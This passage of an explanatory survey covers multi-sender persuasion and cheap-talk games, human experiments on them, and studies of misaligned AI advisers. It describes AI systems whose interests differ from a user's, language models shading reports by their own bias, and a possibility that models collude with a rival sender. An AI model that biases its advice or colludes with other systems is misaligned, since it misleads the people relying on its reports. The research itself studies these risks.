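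Equilibria can also be hard to compute. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that finding one is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Even finding a single sender's best response to the others is NP-hard. A sender who cannot link his signals to the others' has to choose each signal without knowing which of their signals the receiver will see with it, and she may respond differently to every combination.

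### A user who consults several misaligned AI systems

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel, Roth and colleagues (2025) apply commitment to AI systems. A user talks to several systems, none of which shares her goals exactly. Each system commits to a way of conducting the conversation, and the user then decides what to do. They require her utility to be close to a weighted average of the systems' utilities, with no negative weights. This condition is easier to satisfy when the systems differ more from each other.

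In the product example, suppose one system gains an extra 3 from every sale and the other loses 3, but both otherwise share the buyer's interests:

| Quality | Buyer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| Middling | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Bad | −2 | +1 | −5 |

System A always wants a sale and System B never does, so their cheap talk would be worthless. But the buyer's payoff is the average of theirs. If the systems commit, and either could tell her the quality, she gets the full 2/3 in every equilibrium.

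To see why, compare any equilibrium with the outcome under full information. Each system could bring about full information by simply telling her the quality, so in equilibrium none can get less than that would give it. If $u$ is her payoff, $u_i$ is system $i$'s and $w_i$ is its weight, then

$$E[u]=\sum_i w_i\,E[u_i]\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\,E[u_i^{\text{full}}]=E[u^{\text{full}}].$$

She therefore does as well as if she were fully informed. If the weighted average is only within $\varepsilon$ of her utility, she loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by the same argument.

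Collina and colleagues study conversations with several rounds, in which the user and the systems may know different things. They prove that if a perfectly aligned system would let the user learn her best action, she can also learn it in every equilibrium with misaligned systems. A second result needs weaker assumptions about what she can learn and covers a user who tends to choose better actions but not always the best one. In a third, she tries out the systems and then relies on the best one. In both the second and third results, she does nearly as well as she could with a perfectly aligned system.

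The systems must respond to each other, and Collina and colleagues give a counterexample in which they don't. The product example can fail in the same way. If System A ignores System B, it recommends every good and middling product and half of the bad ones, the most it can recommend before the buyer stops following its advice. If System B ignores System A, it gives her no information, because she wouldn't buy without advice. She gets 0, although her payoff is still the average of the systems' payoffs. If System B took System A's recommendations into account, it would tell her which of the recommended products were middling or bad.

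The condition on utilities is just as important. If both systems gained from every sale, both could commit to the rule System A would choose if it were the only sender. Neither would want to reveal more, and the buyer would again get 0.

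## What people and language models do in these games

In experiments with a single biased sender, people usually reveal more than any equilibrium allows. Vespa and Wilson (2016) describe this as the common finding of earlier work, where senders told the truth too often and receivers took them too literally. A second sender therefore has less to add in practice than in theory. Adding one also makes the receiver's task harder, because she has to decide how to use two reports that rarely agree.

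### Two senders and two issues

Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's construction for two issues with 249 students in New York. Each issue was a circle with 360 points, and the state was one point on each circle, so there were 129,600 equally likely states. On a circle, two reports can never imply a state that doesn't exist. Two senders saw the state, and each recommended a point on each circle. The receiver knew the senders' biases, saw their recommendations and chose a point on each circle. In the rounds that counted for payment, subjects earned $20 if the receiver's choice matched their own ideal and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of distance, down to a minimum of $5.

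Each subject played five rounds in each of the three roles, then five more as a receiver who saw recommendations recorded in other groups. The next table shows the three main versions of the game. Its last column gives the receivers' accuracy in the final five rounds, on a scale where 0% means no information and 100% means full revelation.

| Version | Sender X's bias on issues 1 and 2 | Sender Y's bias on issues 1 and 2 | Accuracy |
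|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0°, +60° | +60°, 0° | 77% |
| Partly mixed | −30°, +50° | +50°, +30° | 56% |
| Fully mixed | −45°, +45° | +45°, +45° | 39% |

The three versions are almost the same game in theory, because in all of them the two biases are at right angles and about equally large, and full revelation is an equilibrium. But receivers chose the exact state in 58 of 240 decisions in the separate version, and in 1 of 665 in the two mixed versions.

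Senders behaved much as the theory allows, on average recommending something close to their own ideal point. In the separate version, for instance, sender X added about 48 degrees on the issue where his bias was 60 and almost nothing on the other. The share of exaggerations that pointed roughly in the direction of the sender's own bias was 82% in the separate version and 59% and 49% in the mixed ones.

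Exaggeration of this kind need not cost the receiver anything. Suppose that in the fully mixed version the state is $(100,100)$. Sender X adds his bias once and recommends $(55,145)$, and sender Y adds his twice and recommends $(190,190)$. The receiver doesn't know how much either of them exaggerated, but she knows the directions. If the recommendations are $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(y_1,y_2)$, the only state consistent with both directions is

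$$z_1=\frac{x_1+y_1}{2}-\frac{y_2-x_2}{2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x_2+y_2}{2}-\frac{y_1-x_1}{2}.$$

The formula gives $122.5-22.5=100$ on issue 1 and $167.5-67.5=100$ on issue 2. A sender who exaggerates further in the direction of his bias does not change the result, because the formula cancels the extra exaggeration.

The subjects did not use this kind of reasoning. Vespa and Wilson estimated how much the recommendations on one issue affected the receivers' choices on the other, and in the mixed versions they found no significant effect. Receivers handled each issue as a separate problem, though they did so fairly sensibly:

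- If the senders' biases on an issue were opposed, most receivers averaged the two recommendations and gave more weight to the less biased sender.
- If both senders wanted a higher number, most receivers took the lower recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often close to the smaller bias. A large minority averaged instead.

In the example, averaging gives 122.5 on issue 1, which is 22.5 degrees too high. On issue 2, subtracting 45 from the lower recommendation happens to give 100.

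The same habits explain why the separate version succeeded. When one sender has no bias on an issue, a receiver who takes a weighted average gives him all the weight, as Battaglini's construction requires. Just over half of the receivers gave the unbiased sender at least 95% of the weight. They could do this without understanding why it kept the senders honest.

Receivers did poorly in the mixed versions only partly because they ignored the other issue. Given the senders' recommendations, a receiver who combined both issues as in the formula could have reached 72% in the fully mixed version. The best rule that treated the issues separately would have reached 59%, but receivers actually reached 39%. They therefore lost more by applying simple rules badly than by choosing them. Some of the errors arose because the game used circles, on which two points have two midpoints. In 28% of decisions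 in the fully mixed version, receivers chose on the wrong side on the issue where the biases were opposed, a mistake that is impossible on a line.

It is unclear whether practice would help. Playing fifteen final rounds as a receiver instead of five made no substantial difference, but the recommendations in those rounds had been recorded beforehand, so the senders could not adapt. Senders who could adapt would have a reason to exaggerate more, because a receiver who takes a simple average moves by 5 degrees when one sender adds 10. Subtracting a fixed amount from the lower recommendation is more robust to exaggeration. If both senders add 45 degrees and the receiver subtracts 45 from the lower recommendation, neither sender can raise the receiver's choice by exaggerating more on his own.

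Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever sets the terms of a debate should frame it like the separate version, so that each adviser is unbiased on one of the questions.

### Four states, and questions that cannot conflict

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the same idea in a much smaller game. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the receiver chose one of the four combinations. In the fully revealing equilibrium, sender 1 reveals whether the state is left or right, and sender 2 reveals whether it is up or down. The subjects were 492 students in Taiwan, who played 50 rounds in fixed roles. The table shows how often receivers took their best action in the last 30 rounds. By guessing, they would have done so 25% of the time.

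| Payoffs | What each sender could recommend | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests aligned on his own dimension in every state | Any combination | 45% | 73% |
| Interests not always aligned | Any combination | 39% | 48% |
| Interests not always aligned | His own dimension only | not tested | 84% |

As predicted, two senders conveyed more information than one under both sets of payoffs. How close the subjects came to full revelation depended on how much each sender had to trust the other. With the first set of payoffs, a sender did best to tell the truth about his own dimension even if the other sender lied about his. With the second set, honesty was worthwhile in some states only if he thought the other sender was at least 9/13 (about 69%) likely to be honest.

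Restricting each sender to advice about his own dimension raised the success rate from 48% to 84%, although it did not change the fully revealing outcome. When senders could recommend any combination, their recommendations often clashed, and receivers then sometimes took the action a dishonest sender wanted. With the restriction, the two senders' advice was always compatible, and receivers almost always followed it.

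Lai and colleagues also relabelled the game so that sender 1 had to reveal which diagonal of the two-by-two grid contained the state. This made no significant difference, whereas mixing the issues made outcomes much worse in Vespa and Wilson's experiment. The relabelling probably mattered little because "on this diagonal" and "up" are easy to combine when there are only four states.

The last version of the experiment tested Battaglini's objection to equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs. It removed the state "right and down" but still let sender 1 say "right" and sender 2 say "down". If a receiver hears both, at least one sender has lied. If only one lied, the state is either "right and up" or "left and down". Yet full revelation requires her to choose "left and up" at least 80% of the time, and that action suits her only if both senders lied.

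Receivers chose it 21% of the time. When asked at the end what the state was after such a pair of messages, none of them answered "left and up". Senders took advantage of this, and in the state where sender 1 was most tempted to lie, the rate at which he told the truth fell from 89% to 40%. Receivers correctly followed truthful messages in only 50% of rounds, compared with 84% when all four states were possible. Full revelation was an equilibrium in both games, but it depended on the receiver holding a far-fetched belief in only one of them.

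### Two opposed advisers on one issue

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, studied a hawk and a dove who advise a legislature on a single number. In their main experiment, 320 students in Hong Kong played 30 rounds. The two advisers' biases were equal and opposite, either 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale where the state runs from 0 to 1. Full revelation is possible in both cases because the sizes of the two biases add up to less than 1/2.

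Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium is less informative. If the reports conflict, the legislature ignores them and chooses 1/2. This threat leads the senders to report truthfully when the state is more than twice the bias away from the middle. Otherwise, they reveal only that the state is within that distance.

| Legislature's average loss | Biases of 0.1 | Biases of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One sender, best equilibrium | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
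| One sender, observed | 0.0134 | 0.0383 |
| Two senders, full revelation | 0 | 0 |
| Two senders, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two senders, observed | 0.0094 | 0.0307 |

The subjects did not reach full revelation, and larger biases made the legislature significantly worse off. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that the data favour Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. The direction of the effect supports this, but the individual decisions fit less well. Under that equilibrium, with biases of 0.2, the legislature chooses the middle whenever the state is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the time. Subjects chose the middle, or something within 0.005 of it, in 11% of rounds.

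The predicted advantage of two opposed senders over one was not statistically significant. The single sender revealed far more than equilibrium predicts, which left less room for improvement. Battaglini and colleagues also point to a "confusion effect", in which some receivers who got conflicting reports ignored both and chose the middle. This effect can explain only part of the loss of 0.0307, because those choices would have contributed about 0.009 even if all of them had been unrelated to the state.

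The comparison is also too small to show that a second sender doesn't help. With two senders, average losses were about 30% lower at the smaller bias and 20% lower at the larger one, but each average came from only four independent groups of subjects.

Some subjects played under a closed rule, where the only alternative to the first sender's proposal was a status quo of 1/2. Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted that this rule would convey more information but shift policy towards the proposer. Policy did shift, and with biases of 0.1 the legislature ended up with the proposer's ideal policy about 60% of the time, but the rule did not convey more information. In the published version, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018) conclude that the shift in policy is the stronger effect when biases are small, so the legislature does better if it can choose freely.

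William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon published a similar experiment in 2016, in which the receiver did not know the senders' biases. According to Battaglini and colleagues, receivers in that experiment averaged the senders' exaggerated messages, as many receivers did in Battaglini and colleagues' own experiment. Averaging works well if the senders have equal and opposite biases and exaggerate equally, because the exaggerations then cancel out. A receiver who doesn't know the biases can't tell whether the exaggerations cancel out.

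### When the senders should reveal nothing

In all of these games, the senders can reveal a great deal in equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication* (2020) examines a game in which they should reveal nothing. Two payoff tables are equally likely, and the senders know which one applies. If the receiver picks the right action for the table, she earns 9 Turkish lira and each sender earns 0.5; otherwise, she earns 1 and each sender earns 4.5. Since the senders always want her to be wrong, their messages should be true half the time.

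The 92 subjects were students in Ankara who played in 23 fixed groups. In one part of the experiment the senders reported at the same time, in another the second sender saw the first one's message, and in a third the receiver chose between these two procedures.

| | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were true | 54% | 53% |
| Pairs of messages that agreed | 51% | 46% |
| Agreeing pairs that were true | 58% | 55% |
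| Agreeing pairs that the receiver trusted | 57% | 60% |

Earlier experiments with one sender found significantly more honesty than the predicted 50%. In this experiment, with two senders, honesty was 53% overall, which was not significantly different from 50% ($p=0.057$). This is weak evidence that a second sender makes people less honest, because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold and the experiment had no one-sender version for direct comparison.

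Receivers still trusted agreeing messages more than half the time, although the rate was significantly above 50% only when the senders spoke in turn. This trust was profitable, though the study describes it as excessive. When the senders reported simultaneously, 58% of agreeing pairs were true, so a receiver who always believed such pairs would have earned 5.66 lira on average, compared with 5 for ignoring them.

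When the senders spoke in turn, the first told the truth exactly half the time. The second told the truth 59% of the time after a lie and 54% after a true message, so what little information the messages carried came from the second sender. Receivers who could choose between sequential and simultaneous reports picked each about equally often. They were more likely to choose simultaneous reports if they had just earned the high payoff that way, especially if the two messages had agreed.

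The same study summarizes another experiment by Minozzi and Woon, in which the senders also spoke in turn. The receiver learned more than theory predicts, but no more from two senders than from one, whether the two had similar or competing interests. Krishna and Morgan's results suggest that a second sender should help more when its interests compete with the first's.

### Language models as biased advisers

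In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had language models play the single sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave the model the state (a number between 0 and 1), the model's bias and how its payoff depended on the receiver's action. The model then wrote one short message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

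The models mostly announced the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored how much the messages revealed about which twentieth of the interval contains the state, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full information). With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals and scores 0.183, while the models averaged 0.815, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

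When given the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did.

These results don't show that the models gave up any payoff to be honest. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, and it removed any constant exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a sender who announced the state plus his bias therefore lost $0.12^2=0.0144$. He would have lost about 0.050 if he had used the two equilibrium intervals, because the receiver's remaining uncertainty hurts him too. Announcing the state plus the bias is also a sender's best strategy against a receiver who takes him literally. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results don't show what the models would do if vague messages gave them a higher payoff.

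If several models each reported the state plus its own bias, a receiver who knew one model's bias could recover the state on a single issue from that model's report alone, by subtracting the bias. If she did not know how large the biases were, she could infer from a hawkish and a dovish model only that the state was somewhere between their reports. With two issues and biases in different known directions, she could recover the state exactly without knowing the size of either bias, because the formula for Vespa and Wilson's game removes this kind of exaggeration.

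But a model might report differently if it were told that another sender was also advising the receiver. In the averaging game that Rausser and colleagues analyze, for example, senders also distort their reports to cancel each other's exaggeration. The benchmark tests models without a rival sender, so it cannot show whether they would try to cancel a rival's exaggeration or collude with the rival.
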